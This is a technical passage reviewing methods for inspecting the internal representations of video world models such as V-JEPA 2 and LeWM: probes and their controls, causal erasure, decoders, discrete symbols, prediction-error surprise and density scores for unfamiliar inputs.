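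where $q_{b-1}(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label of item $j$.

A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well compresses the early blocks badly, which increases the total code length. For ELMo's first layer above its word embeddings, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code for the random tags was about five times as long, at 515 kilobits compared with 96. Sending the tags uncompressed would take about 5,100 kilobits.

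Control tasks need some adaptation for video or robot data, where labels change smoothly over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts them by swapping whole trajectories of labels between sequences. In PushT, this would pair each recording with the block angles from a different recording. On one of the paper's synthetic tasks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, probes trained on swapped labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

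A high control score can also result from what the embeddings contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) notes that the method assumes the embeddings hold no information about the random labels, but Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the identity of the word, which embeddings usually record. Similarly, if a video encoder stores each clip's fixed background, a probe can use it to identify the clip and reproduce its label, which is another reason to test the probe on clips that weren't in its training data.

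Even a linear probe can overstate what an encoder has learned, because a network with random weights already turns its input into many different features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed the two coordinates of a simulated point through untrained networks. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. They then tested DINOv3, an image encoder that learns by matching a slowly updated copy of itself, on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. Linear probes recovered the figures' positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probe's regularisation.

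So an overseer who saw a probe result of 0.66 for an unfamiliar encoder could not conclude that training had taught the encoder anything. A probe result is hard to interpret without the random-weights baseline, which takes very little compute to run.

Updating the encoder during the test creates a worse problem, because it can hide what the encoder had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, studied networks that predict the next state of simulated fluids and orbits. Linear probes on the frozen networks recovered the inverse-square law of gravity with a correlation above 0.90, but the correlation was about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned something it hadn't. The networks had predicted a supernova simulation poorly, yet full fine-tuning reduced the average error on its internal energy to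 about 18%.

### Readable but unused

A probe may find a variable that the rest of the system ignores. To test for this, researchers erase the variable and watch what happens to the system's behaviour:

1. Fit a linear probe, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions it reads.
2. Remove those directions from every embedding: $h' = h - QQ^\top h$.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and repeat until probes do no better than guessing.
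4. Run the rest of the system on the erased embeddings and measure its behaviour.
5. Do the same with a random subspace of equal size, since removing anything does some damage.

Skipping the third step can make an important variable look useless, because other directions may carry the same information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a high probe score does not necessarily mean the information matters for the task.

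*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that a robot-control model encoded how the scene would change but made almost no use of that information when choosing actions. Probes could read the coming change from the model's inner layers with an $R^2$ of up to 0.89. Erasing the part of this information that did not follow from the robot's state and actions changed the chosen actions about as little as erasing a random subspace. The eight directions that most affected the actions also held less information about the future than eight random ones (0.41 against 0.71 in the last layer tested).

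*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly updating hidden vectors. Probes could read many task variables, but erasing those variables generally had weak effects or effects similar to random erasure. The same study shows that a poorly chosen outcome measure can hide an effect. Disabling one whole stream of hidden vectors hardly changed the accuracy on individual maze squares but reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points.

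Editing a variable is a more demanding test than erasing it. In a latent world model, a researcher could change the part of the embedding that records the block's angle, then run the predictor from the edited embedding. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires such an edit to lead to the intended future, and to do so more reliably than random edits or edits aimed at a different value.

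A signal that plays no causal role can still help warn that a model is unreliable. *Reading the Room* (2026) identifies a "confusion" direction in the state of a recurrent world model. The state's value along this direction correlated at about 0.39 with the drift between imagined and real outcomes, although the direction did not cause the unreliability. Monitoring requires only that the correlation hold in the situations the monitor has to cover.

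For a planner like LeWM's, which compares embeddings by squared distance, an overseer can estimate a variable's influence without any intervention. Kutluozen and colleagues run the probe in reverse and predict the embedding from the known variables. The resulting $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is the share of the embeddings' total variance that the variables explain linearly. Since two randomly chosen embeddings satisfy

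$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-h'\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h) ,$$

it is also the variables' average share of the squared distance between two random scenes.

For DINOv3, the share was only 0.18, although ordinary probes read the same positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88. In larger versions of DINOv3, probes read the positions more accurately, but the positions' share was smaller. These exact figures would not apply to a planner, which usually compares states of one scene, where less varies. But they show that a probe can succeed on a variable that hardly affects the distance. The Graph-JEPA's field probe passed this way, by reading a tiny remainder of the variance.

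### Physics inside V-JEPA 2

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant). For comparison, they included VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They kept all encoders frozen, mainly used linear probes on the average of all patches, and checked the results with attentive probes.

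The first dataset, IntPhys, pairs possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone or a trajectory reverses. The two videos in a pair differ only at one "breakpoint" frame, so colour and texture don't show which one is possible. The researchers also simulated 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions, at one of seven speeds and from one of seven starting points, and another 280 in which the ball accelerates.

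Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 classified videos as possible or impossible with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Roughly a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. This happened at the same relative depth in all three model sizes and for all three kinds of violation. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

In the ball videos, probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the first layers, but could read direction reliably only from the transition onwards. Between layers 7 and 8 of the Large model, direction became readable from single patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Detecting shuffled frames followed a similar pattern, but counting objects and classifying photographs did not. The transition therefore seems specific to order and motion over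 time rather than a general effect of depth.

The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, so the transition does not require training in latent space. Smaller versions did not show it reliably, and Joseph and colleagues suggest model size, training data or the training objective as possible reasons.

Accuracy on the possible-or-impossible test peaked in the middle third of the encoder and then declined towards the output. A surprise test, which compares predictions with what happens next, confirmed the middle layers' advantage. It used a new predictor for each layer, trained on that layer's embeddings. A planner built on the encoder's output works with the last layer, so if a developer reports the best layer's probe score, an overseer may overestimate how usable the information is to the planner.

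#### Do physical judgments reuse direction?

A conventional physics engine would store the ball's direction once and use it for every purpose. Joseph and colleagues looked for such reuse by comparing the subspaces that their probes read. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold perpendicular unit vectors for the two subspaces, the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$ is

$$\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{\dim B} ,$$

and for random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space it averages $\dim A/d$. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so chance would give 13.3%. The measured overlap with the subspace for possible and impossible videos was 12.9%. Other layers gave similar agreement with chance, and the average angle between the two subspaces was about 70°.

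Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that this rules out reuse is too strong. They trained the two sets of probes on different videos, and a linear probe's weights depend on everything else that varies in its training data, so one shared feature could produce two different sets of weights. Direction also doesn't help detect that a cube has become a cone. The result still makes it unlikely that a single compact "direction" variable drives the judgment.

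The researchers then looked for a shared computation. In the transition layers, some attention heads concentrate on patches that are close together in space and time (a time step is two frames). The researchers blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers only and tested the probes again.

| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
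| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Photograph recognition hardly suffered, so the damage was specific to motion and physics. Blocking nearby time steps reduced the physical judgment almost to chance but left direction largely readable. The combined block made direction unreadable, though the physical judgment stayed above chance. Both tasks need local attention, but they may need different parts of it.

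#### Dozens of dimensions to steer

To see how many dimensions encode the direction of motion, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the features it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. They had to remove about 40 to 50 features around the transition, and up to 80 near the output. The probes' accuracy rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern as features were removed, which is consistent with a code made of paired sines and cosines.

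They also tried to change the direction that the embeddings recorded, so that every video would read as 90°. They split the simulated videos into two groups, built the steering directions from one and trained a fresh probe on the other to measure the result. Before steering, the fresh probe's readings were on average 82.9° away from 90°. Steering along one to five probes left an error above 50°, and steering along 20 reduced it to 11.9°.

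This is good evidence that direction of motion is encoded across many dimensions, which explains why erasing a single probe direction proves so little. The exact number of dimensions is less certain because there are few videos, with only eight directions of motion among them. More importantly, the steering and attention experiments measured their outcomes only with probes. They show which changes make direction of motion more or less readable to a probe, but not whether V-JEPA 2's own predictor would predict a different path for the ball.

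### What a positive and a negative result establish

If a simple probe beats its control task and a random-weights encoder on unseen recordings, the variable is present at that layer, in an accessible form, for inputs like those in the test. The probe can be much less accurate on other kinds of input. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their cartoon scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West. Predictions from probes on DINOv3 had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in the style the probes were trained on, and 0.65 in the other.

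A positive result on the encoder's output also leaves the predictor untested, so *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) applies its readout to the predictor's output instead. LeWM's successful position probe in TwoRoom already suggested that a positive result doesn't establish how well the system will plan. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* makes a closer comparison on PushT between two encoders trained in different ways to make actions recoverable. Probes read the action from the change in embedding almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.846 for one encoder and 0.850 for the other, but the encoder with the higher score had lower planning success.

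When a probe fails to find a variable, the result rules out only the kind of readout that the probe can perform. The predictor is a nonlinear network that takes the whole embedding as input, so it may use information that no linear probe can find. Averaging over patches can also hide a small object, and *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) shows that attention can recover local information from frozen encoders. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe can fail even when the representation is linear in its variables, if the representation encodes many of them in overlapping directions.

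Negative probe results are most convincing when other evidence agrees. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a model whose probe located the pusher with an average error of 163 pixels, compared with about 165 for always guessing the average position. The model's predictions also hardly changed with the action, and the planning cost was nearly flat. These results leave little doubt that the model had not encoded the pusher in any way a planner could use.

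An overseer can strengthen a negative result by showing that the same probe, with the same labels, succeeds on another encoder. Otherwise, the probe may have failed because of bad labels or too little data.

### Searching without a list of variables

Every probe needs a variable that someone has named and labelled. A simulator provides the position of each object automatically, but street video comes without such labels. Overseers also won't probe for variables they haven't thought of, such as black ice.

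Sparse autoencoders partly get around this. They assume that an embedding can hold many more features than it has dimensions, if each feature is active only occasionally and the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features by rewriting each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers first used the method widely on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) applies it to V-JEPA 2.

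Let $\tilde x$ be one patch's embedding after standardising each of its 1,024 coordinates. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\tilde x+b_e)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d ,$$

where $z$ has 16,384 entries and TopK sets all but the 32 largest to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ match the original embedding, up to the same standardisation. Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, and the corresponding number in $z$ shows how strongly it is present. A person can then look at the clips that activate an entry most strongly and try to say what they have in common.

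Tjitrahardja used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for instance in shape or composition. Linear probes detected these changes slightly better from the sparse features (AUROC 0.751) than from the original embeddings (0.702). AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a clip with a change above one without. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the sparse probe had sixteen times as many inputs and a different training routine, and the data were split only once. The result does show that the dictionary kept much of the relevant information.

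Of the ten features that rose most around the moment of change, five could be tentatively described and the other five remained ambiguous. The clearest feature responded when a hand shifted its grip on an object or moved the object. The timing of a feature's peak was barely related to the timing of the change, with no correlation stronger than 0.15.

Even these descriptions need caution. Tjitrahardja inspected five clips per feature, and in each one the feature peaked close to a state change. Hands are usually handling objects at such moments, so a feature with no special connection to hands could have received a similar description. Inspecting clips chosen at random, or the feature's strongest activations in clips without a state change, would have been a fairer test.

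The method also depended on labels. The autoencoder learned its 16,384 features without them, but Tjitrahardja used the annotated moments of change to choose which features to examine. An overseer looking for an unknown hazard would have no such labels and would have to inspect far more features. The reconstruction missed 29% of the embeddings' variance, which could easily include a rare or faint feature. No one has yet tested whether switching off any of these features changes what V-JEPA 2 predicts.

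## Can predictions be inspected when the model outputs no picture or text?

Looking at a prediction directly would be quicker than probing it for one named variable at a time, and might reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Anyone can watch a generated video and notice that a cup has vanished. But LeWM predicts the next frame as a list of 192 numbers, so an overseer has to either translate them into something readable or check them without a translation.

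### What a vocabulary provides

At each position in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. To produce text, the model needs a matrix $W_U$, which converts the list after the last layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the list after an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. This method, the logit lens, works poorly in early layers, which arrange their information differently from the last one.

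Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a correction that they developed at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They measured how a small change in the list $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final list at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

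$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The output ranks the words that the layer's contents tend to make the model produce, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence. The readout showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word was in the sentence. They also checked that what the readout shows affects the model's answers. When the model was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of, swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction changed the answer to rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

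The J-lens finds only concepts with single-token names, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the part of the internal state it describes accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

A researcher could compute the same averaged derivative for a JEPA. It would show the direction in which an internal state pushes the predicted embedding, but the model has no counterpart of $W_U$ to connect that direction with a word, so someone has to build that translation after training. Training doesn't give the coordinates a fixed meaning either, because the predictor can work equally well with stretched or mixed coordinates, as Zhang and colleagues proved.

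### Pictures from a decoder

One way to inspect a predicted embedding is to turn it into a picture. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw camera frames from LeWM's embeddings, without using reconstruction to train LeWM itself. The decoder recovered the visible scene from the 192 numbers in each embedding, so the embedding must have kept a good deal of information about the scene.

How much the picture proves depends on what the decoder could have drawn without help. If training minimises the squared error between each image $x$ and its reconstruction, the best possible decoder is

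$$D^*(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid E(x)=z\big],$$

the average of all training images that share the embedding $z$. Anything that looks the same in every training image appears in the output whether or not the embedding records it. In PushT, this includes the floor and the shape of the block. If the encoder gave all angles of the block the same embedding, the decoder would draw a smear of overlapping Ts, which would at least warn the viewer. A generative decoder, which learns to draw sharp and realistic images, would draw one crisp T at an arbitrary angle, and nothing in the picture would show that the angle was missing from the embedding.

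When an attached decoder or language model draws or describes a scene well, the result alone can't show how much came from the encoder and how much from the attachment's own training. Liu (2026) calls this the attribution problem in *Probing the Latent World*. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes applies even more strongly here, because a decoder has far more to learn than a linear probe does. Two tests can help, and the realism of the pictures matters little in either. The first adapts the random-weights baseline for probes by fitting the same decoder to an untrained encoder and comparing the pictures. The second involves turning the block in scenes the decoder wasn't trained on and checking that the drawn block turns with it.

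### When the decoder meets a predicted embedding

Decoding a prediction adds another difficulty. The decoder learned from embeddings of real frames, and the predictor's output may not resemble any of them. An averaged guess between two possible futures, for example, may match no real embedding. Write the predicted embedding as a real one, $z$, plus an error $\delta$. For a small error,

$$D(z+\delta) \approx D(z) + J_D(z)\,\delta ,$$

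where $J_D$ describes how the picture responds to small changes in the embedding. The training images determine that response only in the directions in which real embeddings vary. If $\delta$ points elsewhere, the picture may change wildly although the prediction is nearly right, or hardly change although the prediction is useless to the planner.

Maes and colleagues gave LeWM three frames of the Cube task, had it predict the rest from the actions alone, and decoded the predictions. The decoded images preserved the general layout of the scene but did not fully preserve finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. The researchers attribute this to the latent representation, but the predictor may have lost an angle that the encoder had recorded, or the decoder may have drawn unfamiliar embeddings badly. Decoding the encoder's embedding of the real frame from the same moment would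 help separate these explanations, because if the angle is clear in that image, the encoder must have recorded it.

Training the decoder on predicted embeddings, each paired with the frame that actually followed, would remove the mismatch and bring the attribution problem back. Suppose the predictor always leaves the block five degrees short of its true angle. The decoder would learn to draw it five degrees further round, and the pictures would hide the error from the overseer while the planner went on using the uncorrected embedding. (Researchers who use a decoder to measure prediction error therefore freeze it first.)

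### Symbols instead of pictures

Liu's own answer to the attribution problem is an attachment that knows no words or images. It compresses embeddings into a handful of discrete symbols:

1. The frozen Large version of V-JEPA 2 turns each 16-frame video into 1,568 patch embeddings.
2. A small trained layer reduces each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 256 and scales it to length 1.
3. The method replaces the result with the nearest of eight reference points, $s = \arg\min_k \|\hat z - c_k\|$. It learns these points from the embeddings, with no labels.
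4. The symbol that occurs most often among a video's patches stands for the whole video.

Liu applied this to 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching, and compared the symbols for three pairs of activities. Each pair stood in for a physical property such as grip or rhythm of movement.

| Pair | Share of videos with the commonest symbol | Reported information about the activity |
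|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | about 100% and 90% | 0.036 bits |
| Kite flying and high jump | about 90% and 100% | 0.036 bits |
| Marching and archery | about 70% and 100% | 0.117 bits |

Telling two equally common activities apart takes one bit, so the symbols carry very little of the information needed. (The percentages imply 0.052 and 0.169 bits, which match Liu's figures when those are read as nats, a larger unit.) All five activities share the same most common symbol. Liu interprets this to mean that V-JEPA 2 represents the physics common to all human movement in one compact region. Eight symbols may also be too few, as Liu acknowledges, and two of the three quantiser settings tried ended in collapse.

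The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported $p$-values, all below 0.001 or close to zero, would imply. Liu explains that the tests treat patches from one video as independent observations, although each activity has only about ten videos. If each video counts as one observation, the difference between archery and bowling depends on a single bowling video with an unusual symbol. The difference for marching depends on three videos, and chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. The activities also differ in much more than the chosen property. For example, archery takes place outdoors in these videos, while bowling takes place indoors.

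The design keeps outside knowledge of words and images from influencing the symbols. But the symbols have no meaning until a person works out which scenes produce them, and the method may draw sharp boundaries across something that varies smoothly. Liu also applied it only to the encoder, and nobody has yet shown that an overseer could use symbols computed from V-JEPA 2's predictions to learn what those predictions contain.

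### Surprise, a signal that needs no decoder

An overseer can also leave the prediction untranslated and wait to see whether it comes true. The surprise at time $t$ is the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what happened next. For a model that sees $C$ frames and predicts the following $M$,

$$S_t = \big\| g_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})\big) - f_{\bar\theta}\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big)\big\|_1 ,$$

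where $V$ is the video, the other symbols are those of the JEPA loss, and the comparison covers only the predicted frames. The measurement needs no labels and no further training. It does need the future to arrive. When LeWM's planner compares 9,000 imagined futures, at most one of them comes about, so surprise can't reveal an error in the plan before the robot acts on it.

Psychologists use a related test on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using pairs of videos that match except for one physical violation. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out again in only one. The model passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing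 would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple simulated scenes; 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more kinds of violation; and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, and so did two multimodal language models when asked which video was impossible. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

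The results varied by property. Five smaller trained V-JEPA models scored 98.1% on GRASP's tests of whether objects need support, while 20 untrained networks scored 58.4%. On GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity and collisions, the trained models did not score significantly higher than the untrained ones. Garrido and colleagues found that such networks could exploit accidental differences between GRASP's videos, which may explain the untrained networks' 58.4%.

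They also chose the number of context frames separately for each property to maximise accuracy on the test videos. The scores therefore reflect the best setting for each property, which an overseer wouldn't know in advance. A single fixed setting lowered V-JEPA's results but left them above chance.

The differences are also small, which is a more serious problem for practical use. For videos of vanishing objects in IntPhys, the impossible video's average surprise exceeded the matched possible video's by about 0.008, on values around 0.57. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016, twice that difference. Comparing matched pairs cancels this background variation, but a robot in a kitchen has no matched normal video to compare against. Garrido and colleagues found that when each video is judged alone, its highest surprise separates possible from impossible videos better than its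 average does. Even so, ordinary events can cause peaks, such as an object entering the frame, which is hard to predict but physically possible.

### A harder benchmark

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to IntPhys with 1,416 videos in realistic settings, many filmed with a moving simulated camera. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or has a brick obstacle, and the ball either keeps going or changes course. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't pass by favouring one kind of motion. Something hides the object for part of every video, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

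| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (a video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' main-set scores are already on the high side, because Bordes and colleagues report the best of several settings. Their table also weakens the case that predicting embeddings is what teaches a model physics, since Cosmos, whose latent space is used to generate video, came within two points of V-JEPA 2 on the older benchmark. The best multimodal language model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6% on the main set, but that result is from mid-2025 and doesn't show how well current models would do.

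Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is a large part of the problem, since these models process only a few seconds of video at a time. Low scores could also mean that surprise fails to reveal information that is in the embeddings, but newer results make that less likely. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained linear probes on frozen embeddings from the Giant version of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. The probes were right 57.9% of the time on unseen scenes, or 54.8% on the original videos without added colour or brightness changes. Probes on VideoMAEv2 did no better than guessing. Joseph and colleagues' probes had reached 85% to 95% on the original IntPhys, so both probes and surprise do worse on the harder benchmark.

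### What else raises or lowers surprise

Hristov and colleagues also built a test in which physics and motion lead to opposite predictions. A simulated ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2 was given the first 12 of 48 frames. Over 256 versions of the scene, its average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it passed through, whether the scene had a solid platform or an opening. The error was therefore higher for a ball coming to rest on a solid platform than for one passing through it, even though only the first is physically possible.

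Testing only the opening would have misled a developer. Hristov and colleagues chose an alarm threshold on separate scenes and applied it unchanged. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible clips) was 80.7% over the opening, 27.1% over the platform and 53.9% overall. The alarm went off for about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which the ball landed on the platform and stayed there.

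Changes with no physical meaning also affect the score. On Physion++, a collection of simulated object interactions, Hristov and colleagues replaced each short window of video with copies of one of its frames. In about 84% of windows, the original scored no higher than the average of its still versions. Some still versions may deserve a high score, since a falling object that hangs in the air is impossible. But shifting the hue of a whole clip or darkening it lowered the error, even though neither change affects the physics. In these tests the encoder processed the whole window, including the frames to be predicted, so the results may not apply to a model that receives only past frames.

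World models that receive actions give somewhat better results. Maes and colleagues moved objects to random places mid-sequence in LeWM's three test environments, and surprise rose significantly in all of them. An abrupt colour change caused a smaller rise that was not significant. Hristov and colleagues tested LeWM and two other such models and found a substantial response to colour changes, although nothing physical had changed. All three models also had higher errors when given reversed actions instead of the real ones, so their predictions do depend on the actions.

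These tests show less when the violations are easy to detect. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes a version that replaces either the actions or the outcome with those from a different clip, then divides the new error by the normal one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model predicts impossible transitions as accurately as real ones. But a mismatch with an unrelated clip is a crude violation, which a model could detect without representing anything subtle. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), which tests models on outdoor robot recordings, found that accuracy reached its ceiling on easy violations, so it reports the difference between the average surprise for altered and for normal clips. The ratio is safer for comparing two models because, unlike that difference and the training loss, it doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings.

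Surprise cannot reflect anything the encoder leaves out, whatever formula is used to calculate it. In Zhu and colleagues' two-ball task, the distances between LeWM's embeddings were unrelated to how far the red ball had moved, so moving that ball to the far side of the scene should add little to the surprise. Surprise can also occur when nothing unusual happens. If a car may turn either way and the model predicts an average of the two outcomes, either turn will produce surprise.

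### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An overseer may also want to know whether an input resembles the training data, since a probe, decoder or threshold that worked on familiar scenes may fail on unfamiliar ones. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, argue that a trained JEPA already contains an estimate of that resemblance. The estimate comes from the part of training that prevents collapse.

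A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2, spread evenly within each range, and training forces the embeddings to spread evenly from 0 to 10. The encoder must then stretch the crowded range over nine units and fit the sparse range into one. Its slope is 9 in the crowded range and 1 in the sparse one, the same ratio as the densities, so the slope at a point indicates how common such inputs were in training.

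With images, the slope becomes the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of every number in the embedding with respect to every pixel value. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how much the encoder stretches small changes in the image. In a space with many dimensions, points from an even Gaussian cloud lie almost uniformly on a sphere, so the same reasoning applies, and the estimated log-density, up to an unknown constant, is

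$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big).$$

For JEPAs that learn from altered versions of each image, the full theorem uses an average over those versions, which the score estimates from a single one. The theorem assumes that training has fully minimised the loss.

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with a known density. The correlation between the score and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. They then computed the score for large image models, including I-JEPA and DINOv2. Pictures of galaxies, which the models had not seen in training, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. The models also tended to rank the same photographs as the most and least typical of a class.

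The score could therefore plausibly flag unfamiliar inputs, but galaxies are an easy case, and the study doesn't report how many unfamiliar images a threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Among ImageNet's birds, those in flight scored high and perched ones scored low, even though perched birds aren't unusual. Flying birds often appear against plain sky, so the score may partly measure how simple the picture is.

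Computing the score takes much more work than computing surprise, because the Jacobian for one LeWM frame has 192 rows and about 150,000 columns. Rescaling a model's embeddings adds the same constant to all its scores, so scores can rank images within one model but can't be compared between models.

The theory also has a limit that matters for rare hazards. If several inputs receive the same embedding, the training objective fixes only their combined density, and the encoder can divide it among them in many ways. For example, if an encoder doesn't capture the sheen of black ice, it gives an icy road the same embedding as a wet one, and nothing in training requires a lower score for the icy road, however rare it was in the data. The score also can't be used to check a predicted future, because calculating it requires the derivative at an actual image, and the predictor outputs only an embedding.

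## Does success on downstream tasks show that the right structure was learned?

Developers most often judge a model by downstream tasks, such as naming the action in a video or moving a cup with a robot arm. Success is good evidence that the embeddings contain what the task requires, in a form another system can use, but much weaker evidence about what else they contain.

### Frozen evaluation and fine-tuning

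In frozen evaluation, developers leave the encoder unchanged after pretraining and use the new task's labels only to train a small network, called a head, on the encoder's embeddings. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers discard the parts needed only for pretraining, freeze the rest and train a light head for each task. The head can therefore learn about a video only through embeddings that the new task's labels did not influence.

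In fine-tuning, the labels change the encoder as well. This often raises the score, which makes it sensible for a product, but the score then reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned from the labels. With enough labelled examples, an encoder that had learned nothing useful in pretraining could score as well as one that had. Fine-tuning can also erase knowledge, as it did with the law of gravity in Internò and colleagues' networks.

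Even when the encoder is frozen, the score depends on the head. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests one frozen encoder on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions. Averaging the patch embeddings gave 43.4% accuracy, and an attentive probe gave 62.0%. *LeVJEPA* (2026) defends the attentive probe on the grounds that pretraining doesn't guarantee linearly separable classes. That is a good reason to use one for testing what the embeddings contain, but not if a planner will compare raw distances.

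A comparison of encoders should at least use the same head for all of them. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives every encoder an attentive probe with about 15.9 million parameters, roughly 5% of the encoder's size, so that no encoder can rank higher because of a larger head.

### What V-JEPA 2 and later models can do

Assran and colleagues trained a separate four-layer attentive probe on V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder, and on several other frozen encoders, for each of six classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy on four of them. Something-Something v2 consists of short clips of hands doing things to objects, and the label often depends on the direction of movement. The label is the type of dive in Diving-48, the task shown in an instructional video in COIN, and the object in a photograph in ImageNet.

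| Frozen encoder | Something-Something v2 | Diving-48 | COIN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 75.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| DINOv2 (trained on images) | 50.7% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 86.1% |
| SigLIP2 (trained on images and captions) | 49.9% | 75.3% | 95.1% | 88.0% |

With larger frames and longer clips, V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2. These results show real differences in what the encoders make available, but also how much the comparison depends on the choice of task. An overseer who saw only the ImageNet scores would choose SigLIP2, which is 25 points worse than V-JEPA 2 at recognising movement.

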